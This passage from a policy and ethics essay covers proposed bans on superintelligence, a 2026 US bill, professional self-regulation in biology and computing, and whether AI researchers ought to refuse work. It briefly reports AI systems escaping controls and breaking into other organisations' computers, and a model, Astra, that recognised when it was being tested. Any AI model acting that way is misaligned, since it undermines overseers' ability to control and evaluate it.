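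5. Member states restrict research into better training methods, because otherwise developers could make more capable systems without using more computation.

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet, but they answer the objection that the signatories have no mechanism in mind, or at least that nobody could think of one. They also explain why one country can't simply go first, estimating that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone.

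However, their plan also partly supports Krishnan's description. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the plan would make training a similar model illegal. People could keep using existing AI systems, but developers would have to stop building better ones long before any resembled a superintelligence. Mowshowitz reads the statement much more narrowly, as covering only work with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence. He adds that its loudest critics don't expect superintelligence in the next few years, so by their own forecasts a reasonable ban would have little effect for now. The statement's wording allows both readings, which helps explain how so many people could sign it.

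The plan only partly addresses Ball's worry about power. Two governments that distrust each other would share control, and each would verify the other's compliance for itself. The council could stop people from building a superintelligence but would not have one itself. But it would have inspectors in every large data centre and a say over which research is legal, and Scher and colleagues admit that this creates some risk of authoritarian rule. They think the risk is greater without an agreement. They are right to make that comparison, because a company or government that built a controllable superintelligence first might have more unchecked power than any inspectorate.

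Other critics doubt that a law can define superintelligence at all. The people who want to ban it have already used several definitions, including two from the sponsors of a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced in September 2026:

| Text | What counts as superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Introduction to the 2025 statement | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks |
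| The institute's launch release | AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks |
| Summary of the 2026 bill | AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so |
| Press release for the 2026 bill | AI that exceeds human performance across most domains |

Both texts about the bill also cover any AI capable of disempowering humanity.

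In the Cybernews poll, 22% of researchers thought AI already performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, so they would have to conclude that the bill's summary describes products already on sale. About six of the 103 thought superintelligence already exists. A court would have trouble applying any of these definitions, but it could apply a limit of 10²⁴ operations without deciding what intelligence is. As with the pause letter, a limit on computation is the better rule, although it prohibits many systems that nobody would call superintelligent.

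### A signatory who works on capable AI

A researcher at OpenAI who signs the statement calls for a prohibition but doesn't promise to resign or refuse any task. Her own work may not be what she wants governments to prohibit, since she can consistently work on other AI systems while supporting a ban on superintelligence. Her position is more awkward if her company describes that work as preparation for superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's introduction to the statement says that many leading AI companies aim to build superintelligence within a decade.

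The ban a signatory has in mind might outlaw her own work. Most versions would allow someone to keep improving a system for reading medical scans, but only a very narrow one would allow someone to keep training AI to design its own successor. A signatory whose work would be banned can still say that she wants one law for everybody and sees no point in stopping alone. But it would be hard for her to support the ban sincerely while helping her employer lobby against every version of it.

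Scientists who signed would also help determine whether the conditions for lifting the ban are met, because their opinions would be part of any consensus. If a company claims that its design is safe, legislators will ask them whether that is true. They then have to answer honestly and disclose any shares that would rise in value if they said yes.

### Bills in the US Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act eleven months after the statement, almost certainly on Wednesday 23 September 2026. The Los Angeles Times published *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that day, and ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* places the announcement on a Wednesday. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* gives the date as 3 September,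 which was a Thursday.

The bill is stricter than the statement. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would prohibit superintelligence outright, with no provision for lifting the ban through scientific consensus or public buy-in. The conditional part is a pause on other advanced AI development, which would last until a new federal department had written safety rules. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", meaning the state would dissolve them. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a copy of the sponsors' press release, quotes Casar as saying the bill would also halt AI that develops new AI in place of people.

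Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out either very well or very badly, and said that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and stressed he wasn't speaking for his employer, expected an existential catastrophe if development continued as it was. Readers can learn more from an endorsement like this than from a signature on the 2025 statement, because the bill contains a definition and sets penalties that could one day apply to the endorsers' colleagues.

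It is hard to say how much the statement contributed to the bill. It may have made a ban seem less eccentric, but Sanders's office justified the bill mainly by recent incidents in which AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped controls or broken into other organisations' computers.

The Los Angeles Times judged the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. In late November, Common Dreams reported that Sanders and Representative Yassamin Ansari were still calling for a ban on superintelligence, after Meta's chief AI officer had warned that it was arriving. Sanders now addressed his demand to "the new Democratic majority". Even if that majority passed the bill, the president could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

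## How a statement becomes an enforceable professional duty

Sanders and Casar want Congress to turn a demand about superintelligence into law. Members of a profession can also set binding rules for one another without legislation, as biologists did in the 1970s, but that took much more than a signed letter.

### Five steps from a text to a duty

Suppose a group of anaesthetists publishes a letter saying that operations should be safer. To turn this into a duty that somebody can enforce, people have to take five steps:

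1. *Define an act.* "Test the oxygen supply before every operation" will do, but "take more care" won't.
2. *Define a group.* The duty might fall on the anaesthetist in charge, so that nobody can assume a colleague has done the test.
3. *Have a body with authority adopt the rule.* A hospital or licensing board can impose it on anaesthetists who never signed the letter.
4. *Find breaches.* Someone has to check the records, or colleagues have to report each other.
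5. *Attach a sanction.* An anaesthetist who skips the test might lose her job or her licence.

The signatories can take the first two steps themselves by choosing their words carefully. The later steps require someone with power over people who disagree with the signatories. A norm in Bicchieri's sense can exist without those steps, but if a few people break it without consequence, others may stop expecting compliance and stop complying themselves.

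### The biologists who stopped

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes how Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor, challenged his colleague Paul Berg about this work. Pollack feared that genes from a tumour virus might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg paused his experiments because he couldn't be certain that he and his staff were safe. In 1973, after other researchers had put antibiotic-resistance genes into *E. coli*, several scientists asked the National Academy of Sciences to act, and its president consulted Berg.

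Berg's committee published its answer in *Science* on 26 July 1974. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to "join with the members of this committee in voluntarily deferring" two types of experiment:

- building new plasmids (pieces of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria) that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they don't already have;
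- linking DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself.

The words "join with" make this a promise as well as a request. The eleven signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had done some of the key experiments, so they were giving up work they could have done. They acknowledged that scientists would have to postpone or perhaps abandon worthwhile research because of a danger that nobody had demonstrated.

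The same letter also contains a much weaker rule, that plans to join animal DNA to bacterial DNA "should not be undertaken lightly". A biologist could tell whether she had done one of the two deferred experiments, but hardly whether she had broken this rule. Most of the 2017 Asilomar principles on AI have the same weakness.

Berg and colleagues also prepared the later steps. They had the endorsement of part of the National Research Council, and they asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to consider setting up a committee to write guidelines. They also called for an international meeting early the next year. Scientists therefore knew when they would review the halt, which made stopping a smaller sacrifice than an open-ended ban would have been.

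That meeting took place at Asilomar in February 1975. About 150 scientists attended, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. They concluded, though not unanimously, that the research should continue under strict rules, and the NIH issued its guidelines in July 1976. These matched the precautions to the type of experiment on two scales:

- *Physical containment* ran from P1, which was ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, with airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out. At P3 the whole laboratory had to be under negative air pressure, so that air flowed in rather than out.
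- *Biological containment* ran from EK1, a standard strain of *E. coli* that rarely settles in the human bowel, to EK3. At EK2, researchers had to use a weakened strain of which, on average, only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required tests in which animals ate the bacteria.

If someone poured ten billion EK2 bacteria down a sink, about a hundred should survive. A laboratory that used both kinds of protection therefore didn't depend entirely on its staff to avoid mistakes.

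The NIH paid for most of this research and could withhold money from anyone who ignored the rules. In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, gave two patients recombinant DNA without the necessary approval, and the NIH later took away some of his funding.

### Why the biologists' rules held, and what critics say

The National Library of Medicine attributes compliance to scientists' sense of professional obligation, their familiarity with NIH committees, and the threat to their funding. It says that scientists universally observed the moratorium, which it calls the first in the history of science. Time's *DOOMSDAY* mentions an earlier attempt at self-policing in 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany, but that attempt restricted publication rather than research. Universal observance is plausible, since few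 laboratories could do the work and their staff often knew each other. But nobody inspected those laboratories in 1974, so the claim can only mean that no breach came to light.

The halt was also fairly easy to keep. It covered two types of experiment and lasted about seven months, until the Asilomar meeting. No company yet sold a product that depended on those experiments. The later guidelines could change as evidence came in, and within a few years researchers came to think the dangers were minimal.

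None of the laws proposed in Congress at the time passed, according to the National Library of Medicine, but the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted its own ordinance in 1977. Legislation mattered because the NIH rules bound only institutions that took NIH money. Private companies could promise to follow the rules, but the NIH had no funding to take away if they didn't.

In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argues that the scientists at Asilomar turned a broad public question into a technical one about containing accidents. They set aside biological weapons and the social effects of genetic engineering, and kept control of the remaining questions. She also thinks the controls were later loosened partly because of commercial competition, not only because of better evidence. The historian J. Benjamin Hurlbut objects to the lesson people draw from Asilomar, that scientists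 should decide which technologies deserve concern while everyone else waits for them.

The moratorium's purpose was to prevent laboratory accidents, so these objections don't show that it failed. They do show the drawback of a definite rule. The committee could list two types of experiment because it left out most of what people feared. An AI rule about testing before release would likewise be easier to enforce than one about concentrated power, but someone who worries mainly about power would have good reason to complain.

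### Ten promises about protein design

A more recent group of biologists used the 1975 conference as its model. AI tools can now design new proteins, which might become medicines or weapons. In October 2023, the Institute for Protein Design in Seattle held a meeting on the risks, which led to *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI*, published on 8 March 2024.

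Unlike the five AI letters, this is a pledge, with ten commitments that begin "We will". The signatories are also a better-defined group, because only researchers who actively develop such tools can sign. Others, such as Yann LeCun, appear on a separate list of supporters. By April 2025 the pledge had 186 signatories, far fewer than the AI letters, but they are much better evidence about one research community.

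The commitments vary widely in precision. The signatories promise to buy synthetic DNA "only from providers that demonstrate adherence to industry-standard biosecurity screening practices", which an auditor could check from invoices. They also promise to avoid research "likely to cause overall harm", but few scientists would admit that their work fits that description. A commitment to report concerning research practices makes colleagues responsible for finding breaches. But signatories may carry out the commitments "in ways that are appropriate for them", so someone accused of a breach can claim to have met the commitment in a different way.

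The organisers of the protein designers' commitments told GeekWire (2024) that they didn't intend to enforce them. They had copied Asilomar's conference but had no equivalent of the NIH to enforce what was agreed. UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* explains that a signature doesn't imply endorsement by the signatory's institution. Companies can still benefit from their employees' signatures. Generate:Biomedicines' *Responsible Use of AI* (2026) mentions, in describing the company's responsible conduct, that several senior staff signed as individuals.

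The available evidence suggests that the commitments haven't changed the field much. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, nearly all released since September 2024. Only 2.5% of them, about 30, have a documented risk assessment. Most of those are general-purpose language models from large AI companies, and about a dozen are specialised biology models. Safeguards are just as rare outside the large companies, with 95% of the leading language models having some, compared with 1.4% of the other models.

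Epoch AI didn't separate signatories from other developers, so these figures don't show how many signatories broke their word. Some developers may have assessed risks without writing about it, and many of the tools may be harmless. But the signatories promised to evaluate their software continuously. If this had become normal practice in the field, more than a dozen or so specialised models would probably have a published assessment. In *AI Can Design New Proteins. It's Time to Build Real Biosecurity Guardrails*, Yassif, Teran and Palmer also find almost no safeguards on biological models comparable to those on the main chatbots.

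Distrust makes enforcement harder still. Curtis, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations*, surveyed a community of protein researchers that included many signatories. Most respondents didn't believe developers' stated safety reasons for restricting access to their tools. Some suspected that Google DeepMind had commercial reasons for withholding one of its models. Under the commitments, risks should never be "used as an unjustified excuse to limit open science", so developers can quote the text to defend either releasing everything or releasing nothing.

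In January 2025 a follow-up meeting produced recommendations for scientists, policymakers and funders, which *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* summarises. Funders could make the DNA commitment a condition of their grants, a step the original organisers left out.

### The warning on mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from "left-handed" amino acids, and most of their important sugars are "right-handed". A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise molecules largely by shape, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses that limit the numbers of ordinary bacteria might be unable to infect it.

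In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria and helped publish a 299-page technical report on the risks. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) recommended that "research with the goal of creating mirror bacteria not be permitted" and that funders refuse to support it (quoted in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). The recommendation holds unless "compelling evidence" shows that mirror life wouldn't be extraordinarily dangerous. They were thus recommending a conditional ban, like the one the superintelligence statement called for ten months later.

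The authors made a request rather than a promise, but their warning is more convincing because some of them were arguing against their own research goals. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports that Kate Adamala had previously worked towards creating mirror cells. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* adds that several authors had seen mirror organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis persuaded them of the danger.

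However, the words "with the goal of" leave a gap. The paper supports continued research on mirror molecules, which might make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. If one chemist makes mirror enzymes for medicine and another makes mirror DNA for data storage, together they may provide many of the parts for a mirror bacterium, even though neither intends to build one. A rule based on what a laboratory builds would be stricter and easier to check, but it might also stop useful medical work.

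Agreement in the field about the danger of mirror life is unusually broad, but none of the responses described here attaches a penalty to creating it. *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" with the warning, but reports that preventing mirror life is proving difficult. In June, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) described scientists who were still pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions. kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports a 2026 warning from the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers, a July RAND strategy for preventing anyone anywhere from creating mirror life, and a conference in Singapore on 28 September.

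Some of the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria wrote in Think Global Health that "scientific self-restraint is not enough" and that governments need lasting policies, because a determined person could ignore what other scientists think. They have more time than people who worry about AI, since mirror bacteria are probably at least a decade away. No company earns money from mirror bacteria, whereas AI companies already sell the systems they are trying to make more powerful.

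### What the computing societies require

AI researchers can build on the codes of ethics that the two main professional societies in their field already have. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) adopted its current code in 2018. One of its principles is "Avoid harm", with harm defined as "negative consequences, especially when those consequences are significant and unjust". Under the code, computing professionals should report signs of danger, and they may have to go public if their managers do nothing. They should also take "extraordinary care" with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, people must reassess it frequently "or it should not be deployed".

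The IEEE, a society for electrical and computer engineers, goes further in one respect, because its members "commit" themselves to a list of duties, which makes its code a promise in Searle's sense. These duties include holding "paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" and promptly disclosing anything that might endanger the public. An AI engineer who joins the IEEE has therefore promised more about public safety than she would have by signing all five open letters.

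It is less clear what an IEEE member has promised to do about extinction. Suppose Priya, a member, helps train models at a company whose head says publicly that AI might kill everyone. The duty to disclose requires little of her, because her employer has already disclosed the general danger. It would apply if she found that the company had hidden a failed safety test. The duty to "hold paramount" the public's safety sounds like a reason to stop work, but the code doesn't specify how likely a disaster has to be before she must stop. Her employer could also argue that careful engineers protect the public best by staying.

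Both societies can expel a member who breaks their code, usually after somebody complains. Figures for how often they discipline people over dangerous products aren't readily available. Even a society that did so regularly would have little power over AI companies, because engineers don't need to be members to work there. The ACM addresses its code to all computing professionals, but it can expel only its members.

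### Conference rules

Conferences have more power over academic researchers, who need publications to get jobs. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences, began requiring every paper to include a broader impact statement. Gupta, Lanteigne and Heath (2020), in *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*, recommended that all conferences do the same, and noted that another, ICLR, had introduced a code of ethics for its 2021 meeting. But they warned that the statements would do more harm than good if they became an "ethics stamp" on badly planned research. They wanted researchers to think about the consequences before starting a project, but researchers usually write such statements after finishing the work.

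NeurIPS made the separate statement compulsory for only one year. In 2021 it replaced the statement with a checklist that includes a question about possible harm to society. Authors can answer "no" if they give a reason. The checklist is easier to enforce than a duty to reflect, because the organisers can see at once whether someone has filled it in. They can therefore punish a missing checklist much more easily than a dangerous project.

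Publishers can sometimes stop a particular paper. In 2020 researchers pressed Springer not to publish a paper that claimed to "predict criminality" from pictures of faces. Springer didn't publish it, although it said its reviewers had already rejected the paper. The researchers' demand was far more precise than an appeal to the whole field because it identified one paper and one company that could refuse it.

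Conference rules have little effect on a company that can release a model with a report on its own website instead of submitting a paper. The leading companies now publish less at conferences, so the rules have the least effect on the people who build the most capable systems.

### A code for claims about safety

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a stricter code of eight principles for that part of the field. An epistemic norm is a standard for deciding when to accept a claim, such as "other people must be able to repeat the experiment". Among other things, researchers would have to publish their data and methods unless doing so was dangerous, report failures as well as successes, invite an independent team to try to find flaws in their results, and keep a list of what they still don't know.

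The requirements become stricter as more depends on the claim. Someone exploring an early idea would have to label guesses as guesses, disclose conflicts of interest and keep a simple list of uncertainties. A company that used a result to justify releasing a model would have to follow all eight principles. If the company withheld information it considered dangerous, a committee with outside members would have to approve and sign the decision and set a date or condition for reviewing it.

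Navaie first looked at ten safety papers and found that none mentioned an independent check of its main claim. But ten papers is a small sample. Even if one in five safety papers mentioned such a check, a random sample of ten would contain none about one time in nine. Nine of the ten papers discussed the limits of their results, so researchers in this field already follow at least one of the norms in a basic form.

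A separate test scored eight well-known papers from 0 to 2 on each principle. Navaie concludes that independent verification and the structured recording of uncertainty both scored near zero in every group. The published scores support this only for uncertainty, because independent verification averaged 0.75 for four papers on training models from human preferences, and 1 for two of the others. A second person scored only three of the eight papers, so the test mainly shows that people can use the scoring system.

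The strongest part of the proposal is its plan for finding breaches. Conferences and funders would check a random sample of accepted papers, and independent teams would have to test important safety claims chosen by lottery. If a conference checks 5% of papers, a researcher who invents evidence in one paper will probably escape, but one who does so in ten has about a 40% chance of facing at least one check (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.4), a risk that a checklist alone wouldn't create.

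Navaie expects competition to stop most laboratories from adopting the code on their own. Navaie therefore suggests that conferences require it for publication, that funders spend 5 to 10% of their safety budgets trying to refute important claims, or that regulators write it into their rules. The same kinds of pressure made the 1976 biology guidelines work.

The code is still a proposal, and it covers what people claim about AI systems rather than which systems they build. A company could follow every principle, accurately report that its model might be catastrophic, and release it anyway. Honest evidence would still help, because other rules about dangerous systems depend on knowing which systems are dangerous.

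### Is AI research a profession?

People who doubt that AI researchers could enforce a duty on each other point out that anyone can become one without passing an exam or getting a licence. American engineers could take a licensing exam in software engineering from 2013, but the organisers dropped it after 2019 because so few people took it. Private companies pay for the most expensive research and own the computers it needs.

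A licence matters because it protects people who refuse to do unsafe work. If a licensed engineer refuses to approve a bridge because it is unsafe, the construction company must find another licensed engineer, who has to follow the same rules and could lose his licence for approving it. If an AI researcher refuses to start a training run, her manager can ask anyone else who knows how. She may lose her job without delaying the run by more than a day.

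However, the biologists working on DNA in 1974, like AI researchers today, had no special licence for their work. They had shared training, reputations they cared about and a funder that most of them depended on. AI researchers have the first two. Relatively few of them know how to train the largest models, so a company might struggle to replace a whole team that refused together. Professions also take time to develop. In the mid-nineteenth century, almost anyone could practise medicine in much of the United States, and doctors gained their present control over entry to the profession only after states brought back licensing.

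The comparison with biology is the better argument, since it shows that a field can enforce rules without a licence. But AI research lacks an enforcer like the NIH, which could stop a researcher's funding without losing any revenue of its own. An AI company decides who gets to use its computers, but it also profits from the work, so it has a reason to be lenient with itself. Medicine got its licences from governments, which suggests that AI researchers would need legislators' help to get similar power.

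AI research has some of the powers of a profession. Colleagues can shame someone who fakes a result, and a conference can reject a careless paper, but the field can't yet stop a company from training a model.

### A rule on extinction risk

No professional body is known to have adopted a rule specifically about extinction risk, though a small national society may have done so unnoticed. Neither the ACM's 2018 code nor the IEEE's mentions extinction. AAAI printed the 2015 open letter without adopting it as policy.

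A professional society could write such a rule quickly. The ACM, for example, could bar its members from authorising a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations until experts outside the company have reviewed the safety plan. The rule would specify what is forbidden and to whom, and the ACM has the authority to impose it on its members.

Finding breaches would be much harder, because companies keep their training runs secret and the ACM can't inspect their computers. The ACM would depend on employees who were willing to report their own managers. It could then expel a manager who broke the rule, but he would keep his job. The rule would have more force if a cloud provider, an insurer or a government refused to deal with anyone who broke it.

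## What a researcher who accepts the risk owes

Neither the ACM nor the IEEE has a rule on extinction risk, so a researcher who takes the risk seriously has to work out for herself what to do. Priya, the engineer from the last section, helps train models at a company whose head says AI might kill everyone. Suppose she agrees with him and puts the chance at 5%. Is it wrong for her to keep doing this work?

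### The argument for refusing

The case against her has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training ever more capable AI systems creates a serious risk of death for people who haven't consented to it.
2. Nobody may knowingly help to impose such a risk without a strong justification.
3. Priya has no such justification.
4. So she must stop doing this work.

Some well-known researchers reject premise 1. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that people exaggerate the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover and that centralised control of AI is the biggest danger. Because he rejects premise 1, the argument that depends on it gives him no reason to stop. Others who know the field well accept the premise. Paul Christiano, who received one of the 2015 grants, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the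 very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

Supporters sometimes overstate the evidence for premise 1. Aaron Scher, who helped write the plan for an international agreement on superintelligence, told TVW that the median AI researcher sees about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". But the AI Impacts question he was citing also covers permanent disempowerment. Still, the premise doesn't depend on a figure that high. Few people would board an aeroplane with a 1% chance of crashing, and Priya is also choosing for other people.

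One objection to premise 2 is that people impose risks of death on strangers all the time, since anyone who drives to the shops might kill a pedestrian who never agreed to the risk. But the risk from one trip is tiny, the pedestrian probably benefits from cars too, and the law limits how people drive. A driver with a one in twenty chance of killing somebody would need a much better reason than shopping. Premise 2 allows for better reasons, such as getting a dying patient to hospital, so the argument mostly depends on whether Priya has such a reason.

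### One engineer among a thousand

A researcher's contribution to the risk can matter even if it is a small part of the total. Suppose 1,000 researchers together add five percentage points to the chance of extinction. With eight billion people alive, that is 400 million expected deaths, or 400,000 per researcher if divided equally.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover made a similar point in 1975 with a story about 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. A week later they have doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 villagers' bowls. No bandit makes any villager noticeably hungrier, yet the villagers lose their lunch again. If the second raid is as wrong as the first, people can do wrong by adding imperceptibly to a harm they cause together.

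Being replaceable is a better excuse, because Priya's share of the harm may be much larger than the difference she makes to it. If the company can fill her post within a month, her leaving may change almost nothing. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that he consoled himself with the "normal excuse" that somebody else would have done his work if he hadn't.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a hard case of this kind in 1973. George is a chemist who badly needs work and opposes chemical and biological weapons. A colleague can get him a job researching them, and if he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take it. If only the results matter, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning ignored George's integrity, because it matters to George that he himself would be doing the research.

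Even if only results matter, George's excuse works only if he would do the job less dangerously than the zealot. Most AI researchers don't claim to be holding their employers back. Fortune reported in May 2024 that experienced AI researchers and engineers had received pay packages as high as $10 million, which companies would hardly offer to people they could easily replace. An engineer who accepts that pay because nobody else is as good can't consistently excuse her work by saying that anyone else could do it.

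If being replaceable excused Priya, it would also excuse the other 999 researchers, although together they create the whole risk. Companies make the same excuse about their competitors. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that under its 2025 safety framework OpenAI might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. If every company had such a rule, they could all lower their requirements to match the least careful one.

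Whether an engineer can excuse her work by saying that someone else would do it depends on how we read premise 2. If the premise forbids making things worse, she may not be violating it if the company can easily replace her. If it forbids taking part in imposing the risk, she is violating it no matter how many people want her job. The second reading fits better with how we judge other conduct. For example, we still blame a getaway driver even if someone else would have driven in his place.

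### Safety work and the benefits of AI

Priya could move to her company's safety team and say that she now reduces the risk. If that is true, premise 1 no longer describes her work. But safety work can also help a company build dangerous systems, by making them reliable enough to sell or by reassuring worried staff and legislators. Much depends on whether the company would act on an unwelcome result. In Rodriguez's account, testers did useful work by telling OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether its model Astra was safe, partly because it often recognised that it was being tested, but OpenAI released it anyway.

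Some people add that researchers can't learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it. NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It* compares this to engineers being unable to really test a spacecraft without going to space. This argument justifies building the systems that safety researchers need, but not building the next one before they have finished studying the last. A halt to new training would leave them plenty of existing models to study.

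A safety researcher could test her excuse for staying by writing down which results would make her leave, or at least object publicly. If she can't think of any, her employer can rely on her to stay whatever she finds.

The benefits of AI might also justify the risk. Dario Amodei promises a world without poverty or disease. Suppose a one-year delay means that ten million people die whom better medicine would have saved. If the delay lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it saves 80 million lives in expectation and is clearly worth it, but if it lowers the chance by only a tenth of a point, it saves eight million, fewer than die because of the delay. These numbers are illustrative and include only people alive today, but they show that a researcher who accepts the risk can consistently oppose delay if she thinks the extra time would hardly reduce it.

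However, stopping work on new models wouldn't take away the benefits of existing ones, so only the extra benefits of more powerful AI should be weighed against the extra risk. The people who would bear that risk also haven't chosen it. A doctor who thinks a dangerous operation is worth the risk still has to ask the patient. Priya can't ask eight billion people, which is a reason to leave the decision to governments rather than her employer.

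The argument is therefore strongest against people like Priya, who directly make the most capable models more capable and don't expect great benefits from faster progress. It is weaker against a safety researcher whose company acts on her findings, and it doesn't apply to someone who improves software for reading medical scans.

### Three hundred out of a thousand

Priya may accept all this and still think refusing alone is pointless. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 researchers train the most capable models and the work slows only if at least 300 refuse. Her own refusal makes the difference only if exactly 299 of the other 999 refuse. If fewer do, her refusal isn't enough to slow the work, and if more do, the work slows without her.

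Let p be the chance that exactly 299 others refuse, B the value to her of a slowdown, and c the cost to her of refusing. Refusing pays only if

p × B > c

Suppose that losing her job costs her 1 unit and that she values a slowdown at 100 units. Then p has to be above 1%. Whether it is depends on what she expects of the others:

| What Priya expects of the other 999 | Chance that exactly 299 refuse | Expected benefit (cost = 1) |
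|---|---|---|
| each has a 20% chance of refusing, independently | less than one in a trillion | almost 0 |
| every total from 0 to 999 is equally likely | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| each has a 30% chance of refusing, independently | about 2.8% | about 2.8 |

She should refuse only in the last case, and even then her refusal would make no difference about 97% of the time. If all 1,000 researchers expect few others to refuse, nobody refuses, even if each would happily give up a job to get a slowdown.

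The calculation changes if she counts everyone's interests, not just her own. Suppose a slowdown would reduce the chance of extinction by one percentage point, saving 80 million lives in expectation. With a 0.1% chance of being decisive, her refusal would save 80,000 lives in expectation, which is worth far more than a job. So "I probably won't make a difference" is a poor moral excuse unless she is almost certain that the total will be far from 300, though the belief explains well why ordinary people, who care about strangers but also have rent to pay, keep working.

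The sharp threshold is also a simplification. If each refusal slowed the work slightly, each would do a little good without having to be decisive.

### A promise that depends on others

A conditional pledge is a promise that binds only once enough people have made it. Suppose Priya signs "I will stop if at least 300 of us sign this". Compare that with refusing alone, assuming that everyone else who is willing to stop does so by the same method:

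| Others willing to stop | Priya refuses without a pledge | Priya signs a conditional pledge |
|---|---|---|
| fewer than 299 | she loses her job and the work continues | she keeps her job and the work continues |
| exactly 299 | she loses her job and the work slows because of her | the same |
| 300 or more | she loses her job and the work would have slowed anyway | the same |

The pledge protects her from losing her job for nothing. It also helps like-minded researchers find each other. If 400 researchers would each stop provided that 299 others did, each may be unwilling to stop first, but all 400 can safely sign.

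If a pledge takes effect only once 300 researchers have signed, someone who expects 300 others to sign can still leave the sacrifice to them. Organisers could prevent this by inviting exactly 300 researchers and requiring all of them to sign, which would make every signature decisive, but then a single refusal would block the pledge.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal on an online forum, describes a pledge to "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least K months if at least N employees of each leading company also signed. The proposal leaves both numbers open and calls for surveying employees first. Signatories could walk away by taking a holiday or unpaid leave, or by coming to work and refusing to do anything except safety work. A website would publish the number of signatories at each company, with the companies' names disguised, and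 would reveal the signatories' names only once enough people had signed.

Secrecy protects signatories from their employers, but it makes false promises harder to detect. The website would have to check that people really worked where they claimed, and the author knows of no risk-free way to verify a work email address. Even genuine signatories might not stop working when the pledge takes effect. If 320 people sign and a tenth of them carry on working, only 288 stop, and they may lose their jobs without slowing anything. Organisers who expect a tenth to break the pledge need at least 334 signatures for 300 people to stop. The author would also let people withdraw if their circumstances change. That is reasonable before the pledge takes effect, but allowing it afterwards would leave signatories with little obligation to stop.

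Companies could also hire replacements. If 300 of 1,000 researchers stop and the companies hire 100 others, 800 people are at work instead of 700, so another 100 would have to stop to make up the difference. One reader of the proposal worried that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The author replied that the companies still need their researchers, but that a walkout may not be able to have a big effect for much longer.

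Rivals abroad are a further difficulty. The proposal covers the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek as well as the main American ones, although the author thinks staff at the Chinese companies might face government scrutiny and worse penalties than losing a job. The pledge may never take effect if it requires their signatures, but if it doesn't, their companies can catch up during the pause. The same reader thought the companies he trusted least were two to five months behind the leaders, so a three-month pause might be safe but a year's pause wouldn't be. Researchers in America on H-1B visas face a different problem, since they would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lost their jobs.

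Companies could make conditional pledges to each other, which would deal with replacement inside each company. But competitors who agree to slow down might break American antitrust law. The law firm Holland & Knight explains in *AI Pacing Agreements* that courts could treat such a deal as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. Governments might therefore have to authorise an agreement before companies could safely make one.

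### Leaving and speaking

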